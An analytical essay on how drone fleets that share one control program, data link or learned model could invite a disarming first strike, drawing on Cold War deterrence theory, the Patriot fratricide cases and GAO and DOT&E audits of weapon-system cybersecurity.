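# Uniform automated forces and the incentive for a disarming first strike

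## What is a disarming first strike, and why would identical machines invite one?

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to remove an opponent's ability to fight back. The idea comes from nuclear strategy in the 1950s, when American analysts worried that a small number of Soviet bombs could destroy the United States' bombers on their runways. A similar danger arises when a state defends itself with thousands of machines running the same program, because one flaw could stop all of them. A rival that knows of the flaw has a reason to attack first, and the state that owns the machines may prefer to use them early, while they still work.

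In a hypothetical dispute over a strait, two neighbouring states can be called the owner and the rival. The owner guards its shore with a uniform automated force: 2,000 uncrewed boats, aircraft and gun posts that act with little human input, run the same control software and receive updates over the same data link. The rival's engineers have found a vulnerability in the software, which is a flaw that lets an outsider gain access or control. They have also built an exploit, a working means of using the flaw. When they tested it on a boat that had drifted into the rival's waters last year, the control program shut down until somebody restarted it by hand. Now both navies are at sea, both governments have called up reservists, and on Friday the owner will send out a routine software update that may close the flaw by accident.

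If the rival's leaders use the exploit before Friday, their fleet might cross the strait past 2,000 idle machines, but they may lose the option for good if they wait. Strategists would call the attack counterforce because it targets the opponent's weapons and their control systems rather than cities and industry.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame between two evenly matched nuclear states in which players faced a similar choice. Some teams received an exploit against the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links that warn a state's nuclear forces and carry orders to them. The briefing said the exploit had a high probability of success and would stop the opponent from launching for an unknown length of time. It also said that the exploit might be traced to its source only in the long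 run, and that nobody could tell how long the access would last. The designers deliberately made the exploit this strong to represent a worst case, and they add that such a capability is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised command system with very few backups. The force in the strait comes close to that condition in its software, whatever its chain of command looks like. Applying their remark to this force is an inference, though, because they were writing about nuclear command.

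The exploit blurs the distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes its opponent is about to strike. It launches a preventive attack to counter a more distant threat, such as a neighbour that will be too strong in ten years, and it normally has years to reconsider. With the exploit, the rival may see no sign of an imminent attack and still feel that it must strike this week, before Friday's update.

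The strait lacks crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Nuclear specialists often use a narrower sense. Schneider and colleagues take their definition from the analyst James Acton, who defines it as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* likewise ties strategic stability to nuclear use. The broader sense is needed here because a crisis between two drone fleets can be unstable even when neither government is considering nuclear weapons.

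### Why Cold War planners feared vulnerable forces more than weak ones

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that two sides with hydrogen bombs would not automatically deter each other, though many Western commentators at the time assumed they would. To deter an attack, a state had to be able to strike back after suffering one, an ability now known as second-strike capability. A large arsenal did not guarantee this, because one outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, each would have roughly one chance in a million of surviving the attack on it.

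Wohlstetter also listed six things a retaliating force must do: run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, get a decision to retaliate and the order to carry it out, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its target. Most of the worry at the time was about physical survival. An exploit could leave every machine in the strait physically undamaged but unable to receive the order.

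In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) turned this into a general rule that a balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He drew a comparison with the gun duel of the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but the one who drew first would probably live, so each had a reason to draw. If both had been certain of living long enough to return fire with a steady aim, neither would have had much reason to hurry. On this view, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

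Schelling showed why having more missiles ordinarily helps the defender. Suppose a state wants 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave the state with fewer than 100, an enemy must fire a little over 200 missiles if the state starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. The number the attacker needs grows faster than the defender's force because the attacker has to target each missile separately.

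If machines share a flaw, an attacker no longer has to destroy each one separately. Suppose each of the 2,000 machines in the strait has the same 10 percent chance of survival as Schelling's exposed bombers. If each survives or fails independently, about 200 will be left, and almost never fewer than 150. If they all survive or fail together, depending on whether one exploit works, there is a 90 percent chance that none will be left and a 10 percent chance that all 2,000 will. The average is 200 in both cases, but the attacker can count on facing survivors in the first and will probably face none in the second. Building another 2,000 copies with the same flaw would not change the 90 percent figure. Engineers call the failure of many units at once from a shared cause a common-mode failure. Schelling was writing about physical destruction, so extending his argument to software is an inference,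 and it holds only to the extent that the machines share the flaw.

Vulnerability also gives the owner less time to decide. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents and false alarms lead to war only through somebody's decision, and that the decision is dangerous mainly when there is an advantage in acting quickly. A government whose forces can survive an attack can wait for better evidence that war has begun, and its opponent, knowing this, can be calmer too. A government with exposed forces cannot safely wait, and its opponent has to allow for that. Schelling applied the same logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calling weapons that could not survive to strike second "strike-first" weapons, whatever their owner intended, because an enemy will read their deployment as a sign that the owner expects to go first. If that is right, a defensive force with a known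 shared flaw could look like an offensive one.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack grows as each side comes to fear what the other fears. He found no gradual spiral between two calculating players who both know the basic risks. Either the initial risk is large enough to make one of them attack, in which case both do, or it changes nothing. A spiral could arise, however, if the players reacted out of nervousness, each becoming more likely to shoot as the other did, or if a group decided by a vote that shifted with its fear of attack. It could arise even with single calculating players if their decisions depended on an imperfect warning system, which may raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Governments in the strait would decide in groups and rely on fallible sensors, so they could well meet those conditions.

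The systems that direct these weapons got less attention. Bruce Blair's Brookings study, *Strategic Command and Control*, found that American leaders and defence analysts had concentrated on the strength and survival of forces and neglected the vulnerability of command. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later US secretary of defense, gave the example of the president's airborne command post. No Soviet missile could target the plane in flight, but it was easy to destroy on its airstrip, because a missile from a submarine just offshore could arrive within ten minutes and the crew needed several of those minutes to take off. Leaders who know that an enemy can destroy their weapons in this way may decide that they have to act quickly on spotty information, and may come to see the choice as one between using their weapons and losing them. This is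 usually called use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

In a passage from *Managing Nuclear Operations* that Schneider and colleagues quote, Carter (1987) warned that alarming analyses could make the superpowers' nuclear command staffs so afraid of their own vulnerability that they "take seriously the need to strike first". An analysis could cause this fear before an enemy had done anything. For the owner in the strait, the equivalent would be a memo from its own security testers reporting that every boat has the same flaw. A navy that stands to lose its drones may well take such a memo more calmly than the staffs Carter described, who stood to lose the means of retaliation altogether.

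### The argument as six claims

Put together, the case that uniform automated forces invite attack comes down to six claims.

1. A shared flaw exists. It has to be present in most of the force, and an outsider has to be able to reach it. Two thousand boats with the same bug in a component that never touches a network are not at much risk.

2. A rival finds it. The rival must also turn it into a working exploit before the owner repairs the software, whether on purpose or in the course of some unrelated update.

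3. The rival trusts it. This may be the hardest of the six. The rival can try the exploit on one captured boat, but it cannot rehearse against the whole force without giving the secret away, so its leaders would be starting a war on their engineers' word.

4. Striking beats waiting. An exploit that works perfectly does not by itself make war attractive. The owner may have crewed ships, allies or nuclear weapons that the exploit leaves alone, and the rival has to compare the likely result of a war with the peace it already has.

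5. The owner learns of the danger. The news could come from an audit, a spy or a failed intrusion, and it could easily be vague: something is wrong with the boats, and the other side may know what.

6. The owner reacts dangerously. It might attack first. It might turn to predelegation, which means giving lower commanders advance authority to use weapons if they lose contact with their leaders, or let the machines act with even less human input than before. It might also simply fix the software, which is why this claim needs evidence of its own.

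The first four claims are enough to produce an attack by the rival, even if the owner never suspects anything. The last two can do damage without the others, because a government can panic over a flaw that does not exist or that no rival has found. The two groups also affect each other. An owner that learns of the flaw may repair it, which makes the exploit useless, and a rival that expects the repair has a stronger reason to act at once.

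An argument that needs several claims to be true at once is easy to overrate. Carter's 1985 article contains a diagram of a limited nuclear war that goes according to theory, with an attack, a measured reply and a halt. Carter broke it into eight steps, arbitrarily gave each a 10 percent chance of going wrong, and found that the war followed the diagram only 43 percent of the time. In the strait, if each of the four claims about the rival has a 90 percent chance of being true, all four hold together about 66 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance, all four hold about 6 percent of the time. These numbers are as arbitrary as Carter's, and multiplying them assumes that the claims are independent, which they probably are not. A developer careless enough to leave one such flaw has probably left others, and a rival with several exploits will trust the set more than it would trust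 any one of them.

An attack on the boats could also have consequences beyond the strait. If the owner's nuclear forces use some of the same sensors, links or bases, an overlap known as entanglement, the attack could put nuclear retaliation in doubt. The result might be inadvertent escalation, which neither side intends but which results from how they fight a conventional war. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, distinguishes this from deliberate and accidental nuclear use, and argues that highly centralised nodes can create an incentive for deliberate escalation, while entanglement and complexity make inadvertent and accidental use more likely. A uniform force that also shares its links with nuclear forces could create both the incentive and the added risk of unintended use.

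No public case shows a war that began because of a shared flaw in an automated force. Even for nuclear command, Schneider and colleagues note, there is no large database of exploits or vulnerabilities to study, so they turned to wargames. In a later article, Schneider complains that far too much of the writing on cyber operations and nuclear instability rests on unfounded hypotheses about what the operations can do and how leaders would respond. The argument about automated forces has even less direct evidence behind it. It has to draw on nuclear strategy for the logic of striking first, on audits of mostly crewed weapons for the kinds of flaws military software contains, and on work on autonomous weapons.

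The comparison with nuclear strategy is imperfect. The roundtable's *Introduction* describes swarms of autonomous machines as hunters that might one day put missile submarines and mobile launchers at risk, whereas in the strait the swarm is the target. A state that loses its drones has lost much less than one that loses its nuclear deterrent, so the owner has less cause to panic. The rival also has less to fear from attacking, since switching off 2,000 unoccupied machines kills nobody directly and seems unlikely to bring a nuclear reply. The comparison may therefore overstate the danger from a frightened owner and understate the danger from a tempted rival.

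## How can one flaw disable a whole force?

One flaw can disable a whole force only if it lies in something that all the machines use. The 2,000 boats, aircraft and gun posts in the strait share a control program. Automated forces usually share other things too, such as a radio link, a satellite navigation service or a make of chip. The machines in a force can differ in one of these layers and be identical in another. The table below lists seven such layers and reflects how these systems generally work, but the result in a real force would depend on its design.

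| Shared layer | What it does | What may happen if an outsider compromises it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Recognises targets and obstacles from patterns in its training data | Every machine with the model misreads the same scene in the same way |
| Control software | Steers the machine and operates its weapons | Every machine freezes or takes the same wrong action |
| Data link | Carries orders out and reports back | Machines lose contact, and stop or carry on with old orders |
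| Update channel | Delivers new software, settings and encryption keys | The owner's own delivery system spreads a bad change through the force |
| Satellite navigation | Supplies position and time | Machines lose their position or rely on a wrong one |
| Chips | Run all the software | Machines fail whatever program they run, and an update may not cure them |
| Command hub | Combines reports and assigns tasks | Working machines get no orders, or false ones |

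These failures can make the machines stop, keep operating on false data, or attack their own side. A rival planning a disarming strike only needs to stop them. Deceiving them or making them attack their own side probably requires more knowledge of how they behave, but could also do more damage.

### Machines that stop

A shared flaw can disable identical machines all at once, even without an enemy attack. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the first deployment of eight American F-22 fighters to the Pacific. When the jets crossed the international date line, all their computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed the problem. Having eight jets gave no protection against the failure because they all ran the same software and met the same unexpected condition.

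Large programs always contain some errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the one in the F-35 fighter, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be useless to an attacker, but in a force that runs a single program, every machine has the same errors.

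A failed data link can have much the same effect as a failed program. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, Reuters, 2026) reports that a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour in August 2025. Internal Navy documents listed several such disruptions. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites and could presumably keep working after losing many of them to an attack, but it went down everywhere at once, which suggests that something common to the whole network failed. Scharre describes a physical parallel at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators because they stood on low ground behind flood walls that the wave overtopped.

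The supplier of a link can also restrict it deliberately. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), SpaceX restricted the Ukrainian military's special accounts on the night of 14 October 2026, at the request of the White House and without warning. Drones across the combat zone began to lose their connection above speeds that ranged from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the drone and the unit. Service had not fully recovered two days later. One Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control, and some Ukrainian systems did not need the link. Switching the others may be hard, because any alternative has "massive drawbacks", according to Altman's *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* (2026).

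An uncrewed force also lacks people to notice and repair faults. Panter and Falcone (2022) point out in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* that sailors hear an engine making an odd noise, clean a clogged water intake or push a loose cable back in. On an uncrewed ship, computers do this monitoring, but they depend on the power and cooling they monitor, so a small fault can make itself worse. If ships have the same components or architecture, some failures may affect several of them.

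Panter and Falcone also show why the update channel matters in ordinary service. The ships need regular changes of encryption key, and if a new key loads incorrectly, somebody has to fix it remotely. Sending a technician to each machine would avoid the risks of remote updates, but with 2,000 machines at sea it would be slow, and known flaws would stay unfixed in the meantime. Panter and Falcone add that an enemy who captured a broken-down ship might use it to get into the fleet's network. The rival could try this with the boat that drifted into its waters.

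### Machines that work on false data

An owner will soon notice if its boats stop, but may take much longer to notice that they are reporting empty water where there are ships. In the article on nuclear networks, Schneider ranks attacks on data as the most dangerous cyberattacks for escalation, ahead of attacks that shut down a facility. Even small manipulations could lead operators to distrust all the data they receive, especially if they do not understand how the software produced it.

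Deceiving one or two sensors is usually not enough to mislead a whole force. Schneider notes that when software combines readings from many sensors, it can, at least in theory, discard a wrong one. This works only if the sensors make different mistakes. If 2,000 machines interpret camera images with the same learned model, something that fools one will probably fool many others, and their false reports will confirm each other. The software might even discard a correct report from a machine that uses a different model.

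Programs that learn from large sets of examples can make mistakes that people find hard to anticipate. Scharre describes an experiment on one kind, neural networks, that generally recognised objects about as well as people did. The networks also identified patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Those networks are more than ten years old and their particular errors may not matter now, but copies of a newer model would still share whatever errors it has.

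Machines of different designs can share the same AI model. In *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, describes a January 2024 agreement for retrainable AI models that could run across a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Two boats with different hulls and engines could then have the same blind spot.

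Satellite navigation creates a similar dependence. Schneider warns that reliance on GPS, or on its Chinese and Russian counterparts, may give many weapons the same weak point. A weapon that navigates only with its own instruments avoids this risk but may give up some precision and control.

### Machines that turn on their own side

Scharre, then at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, was mainly concerned with weapons that attack the wrong targets. Scharre argued that identical weapons are likely to contain the same software flaw, so a military has to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type could do together before anyone stopped them. The worst outcome would be "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces. Hacking, an enemy trick, a bug or an unforeseen situation could cause it.

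The damage depends heavily on how soon a person can step in. To show this, Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, supposing that each has the same fault and mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets.

- HARM is a missile that a person fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find a wrong target, and the operator can simply stop firing.
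- Harpy is a flying munition that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and then crashes into a radar. The operator may be unable to recall those already in the air, but each can hit only one wrong target.
- A hypothetical reusable drone would search as widely as Harpy and ask a person to approve each target. The person could halt the attacks after the first mistake.
- The same drone without human approval could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

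The fault is the same in each case, but only the last weapon, the drone, could keep repeating it without anyone deciding again to attack. If a whole fleet of these drones had the fault, the damage would grow with the size of the fleet.

People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make exactly the same one. A soldier who hears a radio order to fire on friendly troops may also dismiss it as an enemy trick. A machine has no equivalent safeguard unless its designers have built one in.

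The main military case in Scharre's paper is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew after its computer misclassified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft should have caught the error, but it performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The operator, the last safeguard, accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot. A day later an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

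After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator, either not knowing or forgetting that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, switched it from standby to ready. It immediately launched a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

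The two shoot-downs made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But they were very rare relative to the number of opportunities, since the Army had deployed 60 batteries, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A fault that appears once in a million encounters will probably appear somewhere if the force is large and busy enough.

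The operators did badly at preventing individual shoot-downs, since one approved the first and another accidentally triggered the second. They did better at stopping the error from spreading, because people took back control once it was clear that something was wrong. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. That seems right for the Tornado, because the conditions behind that shoot-down could easily have come up again, but the F/A-18 shoot-down was probably a freak event. Nobody hacked the Patriots, and the 60 batteries did not fail together, so applying the case to a deliberate attack on a uniform force is an inference.

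### How the layout of a network changes the danger

A force can also fail all at once because too much of it depends on a few points. Schneider analyses this problem by treating nuclear forces as networks whose nodes are sensors, weapons and command posts. A node with several links to others is a hub. According to percolation theory, which studies how networks fall apart as they lose nodes or links, a network of many small nodes with several paths between them can lose a very large number of them at random and still work. The internet is the usual example. A network with a few large hubs and few paths between them breaks down after far fewer losses.

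Schneider then asks whether a state's nuclear and conventional forces use separate networks or entangled ones. Together, the two distinctions give four cases.

| | Large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Deliberate nuclear use is likeliest here | Stands up best to cyberattack, but costs the most and runs the least efficiently |
| Entangled networks | Inadvertent nuclear use is likeliest here | Accidental nuclear use is likeliest here |

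The attacker's confidence explains most of the table. If a few hubs hold a network together, an attacker can be fairly sure that disabling them will do widespread and lasting damage. If the network is also separate, the attacker knows which forces it is hitting. Schneider therefore expects the temptation to strike first to be strongest when large hubs serve only nuclear forces. Entangled hubs carry a different danger, because a state may attack one to win a conventional battle and unintentionally damage its opponent's nuclear forces.

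With many small nodes, no single target is as attractive, and the attacker cannot predict how much of the network will fail, though the owner may not know either. If the nodes are also entangled, the network can become so complicated that a fault or a limited attack has effects nobody foresaw, which is why Schneider associates this design with accidents. Keeping the nodes separate avoids most of these problems but costs the most. The four cells are hypotheses drawn from network theory, and Schneider did not test them against a set of real attacks.

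The resilience of many small nodes against a cyberattack depends partly on their being different. Schneider argues that if platforms are varied, an attacker needs a separate exploit and means of access for each type, which takes time and money. A footnote adds that buying a large quantity of sensors from one vendor could create weaknesses across different missions. The force in the strait has 2,000 small nodes and can easily spare any one of them, so its layout alone might place it in the right-hand column. But identical boats could all fail at once, like a network that loses its only hub. This extends Schneider's argument beyond nuclear forces, but the reasoning does not depend on what the weapons carry.

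Varying the software could make a disarming strike less likely to succeed. Suppose the owner divides its 2,000 machines into five groups of 400 with unrelated software, and the rival has built an exploit for each group. If each exploit independently has a 90 percent chance of working, all five will work about 59 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single exploit against machines that all run the same program. If each has a 50 percent chance, all five will work about 3 percent of the time. The rival also has to find five flaws before it can try to disable the whole force.

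The benefit shrinks if the five groups still share another layer. If they all need the same command hub to fight, a rival that can disable the hub does not need to attack the five programs. Shared chips create the same problem. Schneider considers a hidden weakness in a component used by many different weapons the most dangerous target, because a state able to exploit it might risk a first strike. It is also the most difficult target, because the attacker would have to spend years infiltrating suppliers.

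### Why militaries standardise anyway

A government might have good reasons to accept some fragility in a centralised network. Such a network can pass information quickly and keep tight control over who gives orders, which matters a great deal with nuclear weapons. Schneider notes that a network can in principle be resilient, efficient and well controlled at once, but that such networks are complex and often expensive to build and run.

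With drones, labour is a large part of the argument. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each American drone still needed at least one trained operator to control it remotely in all but the most basic tasks. At that ratio, a force of thousands would need thousands of operators. The Pentagon's proposed answer is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a person's plain-English instructions into detailed commands for a group of machines. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a 19 November announcement in which the Pentagon said it had advanced the programme. The Pentagon's reasons for the programme include faster responses and a lighter workload. The software is supposed to work with any make of vehicle.

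The Army wants a common layer for similar reasons. In June 2026 it chose the defence company Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the shared data layer of its new command system, and in October it awarded the company up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the system to more units, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). Anduril argues that a common layer lets the Army add a sensor or weapon without rebuilding everything underneath, and says that no single firm should control every part of the system. Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* describes related efforts in the Air Force, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command.

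Shared control software changes the human brake that Scharre describes. One person in charge of 40 boats may be able to halt them all with a single order, which is faster than reaching 40 separate operators. But that person cannot examine 40 targets at once, and the order will reach the boats only if the link still works. If the flaw is in the orchestrator itself, the halt order may depend on the same program that is failing.

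### How uniform real fleets are

Machines with the same name can differ in design, hardware and software. The F-35, an American-built fighter, has a pilot, so it is only an analogy for an automated force, but its software is unusually well documented. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes three variants: one for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically and one for aircraft carriers. It also describes two generations of computers, the older TR-2, which uses the 30 series of software, and the newer TR-3, which uses the 40 series.

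By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 812 F-35s of all kinds, and the manufacturer had delivered 158 with TR-3 hardware. Therefore, at most about a fifth of the American fleet had the newer computers. An exploit that worked only on the 40 series would not affect the great majority of the aircraft.

The two groups are not fully independent. Engineers produced the TR-3 capability largely by moving the TR-2 capability onto new hardware, so some flaws may have moved with it. The programme also has a common logistics system, ALIS, which it is replacing with ODIN. DOT&E recommends fixing ALIS's known security deficiencies before transferring its software to ODIN, presumably so they do not carry over. Counting hardware versions would therefore overstate how many separate flaws an attacker needs.

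Maintaining two versions has also contributed to delays. The programme planned three iterations of the latest TR-2 software but needed at least thirteen, and DOT&E attributes some of the delay to work on the TR-3 upgrade. The fleet received no new combat capability in the 2025 fiscal year. A navy that maintained five control programs for its drones might have similar trouble, because it would have more code to check and fewer engineers for each program. It might take longer to fix the flaws it found. Small failures could therefore become more common, even though variety would make a single catastrophic one less likely.

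American plans for uncrewed fleets also mix variety with uniformity. The Air Force wants 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) names two types, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril. Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that six other companies will compete to develop the software that flies them. One software flaw may reach only part of the fleet if the Air Force keeps several of the competing software programs, but if it picks a single winner, both types of aircraft could have the same flaw.

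Smaller drones will come from more sources. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition. Some of the variety is accidental. When the Army tested its new command system in July 2026, soldiers were using drones that nobody had yet connected to the system.

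The vehicles in these programmes come from many makers, but they increasingly share the software that directs them. A rival seeking one flaw that would affect most of the force would find that software a more valuable target than any single model of drone. The damage would depend on what each drone does when its orders stop or no longer make sense. A drone that can finish its task alone would keep working if the hub were lost, and one with its own safeguard against attacking friendly forces might reject a false order to do so. But a drone that keeps fighting without contact is harder for its owner to call off.

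## What have government auditors found in weapon systems?

Nearly all the major American weapons that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had security flaws serious enough to threaten their missions. This was the main finding of *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The finding is relevant to the first of the six claims, that a shared flaw exists and an outsider can reach it. The audit covered aircraft, ships and communication systems with human operators, so applying its findings to automated forces requires inference.

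Experts had been giving warnings since at least 1991. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, gave one in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The board reported, in a passage GAO quotes, that "the adversary is in our networks". It also found that the Pentagon had protected the hardware of its weapons with great care but had put less money and attention into the computing inside them and the IT systems that support them.

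The people who bought weapons gave security little attention until about 2014. Before then, programme offices tried to avoid security tests, reasoning that they had no security requirements to meet. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably owns a whole generation of weapons whose designers did not think enough about security. Adding protection later is harder and costs more, and an old weapon can endanger a newer one that connects to it.

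### How test teams took control

GAO staff read the reports of military test teams instead of attacking any weapons themselves. These teams play the part of an enemy late in a weapon's development, while there is still time to fix what they find. The staff also interviewed testers, officials from nine weapon programmes and the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect military systems.

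Test teams rarely needed sophisticated tools. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data, and another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

Several weapons contained commercial or open-source programs whose default passwords nobody had changed. Testers looked up the passwords online and gained administrator rights. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a test official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined enemy could spend months breaking in. The unchanged defaults matter more for a uniform force, because if a shipyard installs the same program with the same default password on 2,000 boats,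 a rival who looks it up can use it on every boat it can reach.

Stopping a weapon was sometimes easier than controlling it. In some cases, a simple scan to see what parts of a system responded shut some of them down. One test had to stop for safety reasons after the team ran a scan. Scanning takes little skill, but a rival would gain little from a crash that the owner could fix by restarting the machines.

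Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", the testers' term for people who can physically reach a system but aren't authorized to use it, such as visitors touring a ship. An uncrewed boat may be more exposed to near-siders than a crewed one because nobody is aboard to stop them.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

One test team worked inside a weapon system for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another was deliberately "noisy", but the operators still missed it. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack that puts it out of service, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another case, the alarm software correctly flagged the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. GAO also read of several systems that had recorded the intrusion in logs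 nobody checked.

Operators who knew about an attack could not always deal with it. In one test, they tried to block the intruders, who easily got around their efforts. In another, they needed outside help to restore the system.

These results weaken one reason for the rival to distrust its exploit, which is that the exploit is hard to test in secret. If the owner's staff treat odd crashes as routine, the rival could try the exploit on a few boats on patrol and see whether it works. With no sailors aboard, the owner might be less likely to notice, or more likely if it has software that compares crashes across the fleet. The audit has no evidence on either possibility.

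### Known flaws that stayed open

In one case a programme office had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had worked out a solution, and they blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier testers had reported.

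There are also good reasons to patch weapons slowly. A faulty patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or a missile. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons must return to particular places to receive new software. Meanwhile, makers of commercial software usually announce their patches publicly, which shows attackers where to look for flaws in any weapon that has not yet been patched.

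The owner in the strait can update all its boats over the data link, so it may be able to fix a flaw much faster. But if it tests each update as carefully as a missile programme would, the flaw could stay open for months. The rival would then have more time to build an exploit and less reason to rush to use it.

### Were the tests realistic?

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons no team had yet assessed. Officials at one agency had no test results to support this and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Others disputed their test results, saying that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would and had asked the programme for details of the system's design.

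Test organisations and NSA officials rejected this objection. They said that an enemy does not face test teams' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps a team imitate a capable state, which could get it by spying. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Teams looked for the easiest way in rather than every flaw. They mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally left out industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines. In one case they could not attack a contractor's corporate networks, even though the weapon used them. GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knows about are probably a small fraction of the total.

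The testers' reply is convincing about the number of flaws, because a team that finds several in 41 hours has almost certainly missed others that a foreign intelligence service could find in a year. AI tools that search code may make that search much faster. The reply is less convincing about access. Testers who start with design details and permission to connect can show what an intruder could do once inside, but they have not shown that a foreign navy could get inside.

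### The picture in 2026

Public test results have improved a little since the audit. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) judged 6 of the 12 systems it assessed in the year to September 2025 to be survivable, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Over the previous nine years, it had judged 40 of 132, or 30 percent, to be survivable. Four of the other systems in the latest report were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. Twelve is a small sample, and if the true rate were still 30 percent, there would be about a 12 percent chance of six or more passing. The office also considers physical attack and electronic jamming when it judges survivability, so the figure is only a rough guide to software security.

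DOT&E also reports that red teams, the Pentagon's own hackers who imitate an enemy, are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. The defences may have improved, or the red teams may not have kept up, since the office wants them to have more resources. The red teams' results alone are not enough to tell which.

Some programmes are testing less, or later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed security assessments before the milestones those assessments are meant to inform. Among programmes on a faster route, which is supposed to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, only 4 of 19 had completed or planned the key assessments before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Several programmes test later than the guidance recommends, when flaws are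 harder to fix. A military in a hurry to buy drones might well be tempted to do the same.

Most programmes also lack a strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every user and device, including those already inside its network. In a uniform force, such checks might stop an intruder on one boat from reaching the others. Some programmes said they had not developed a strategy because they had no network connection. Officials similarly told GAO in 2018 that their weapons typically had no direct connection to the internet. The auditors replied that attackers have less obvious ways in, such as radio and radar receivers.

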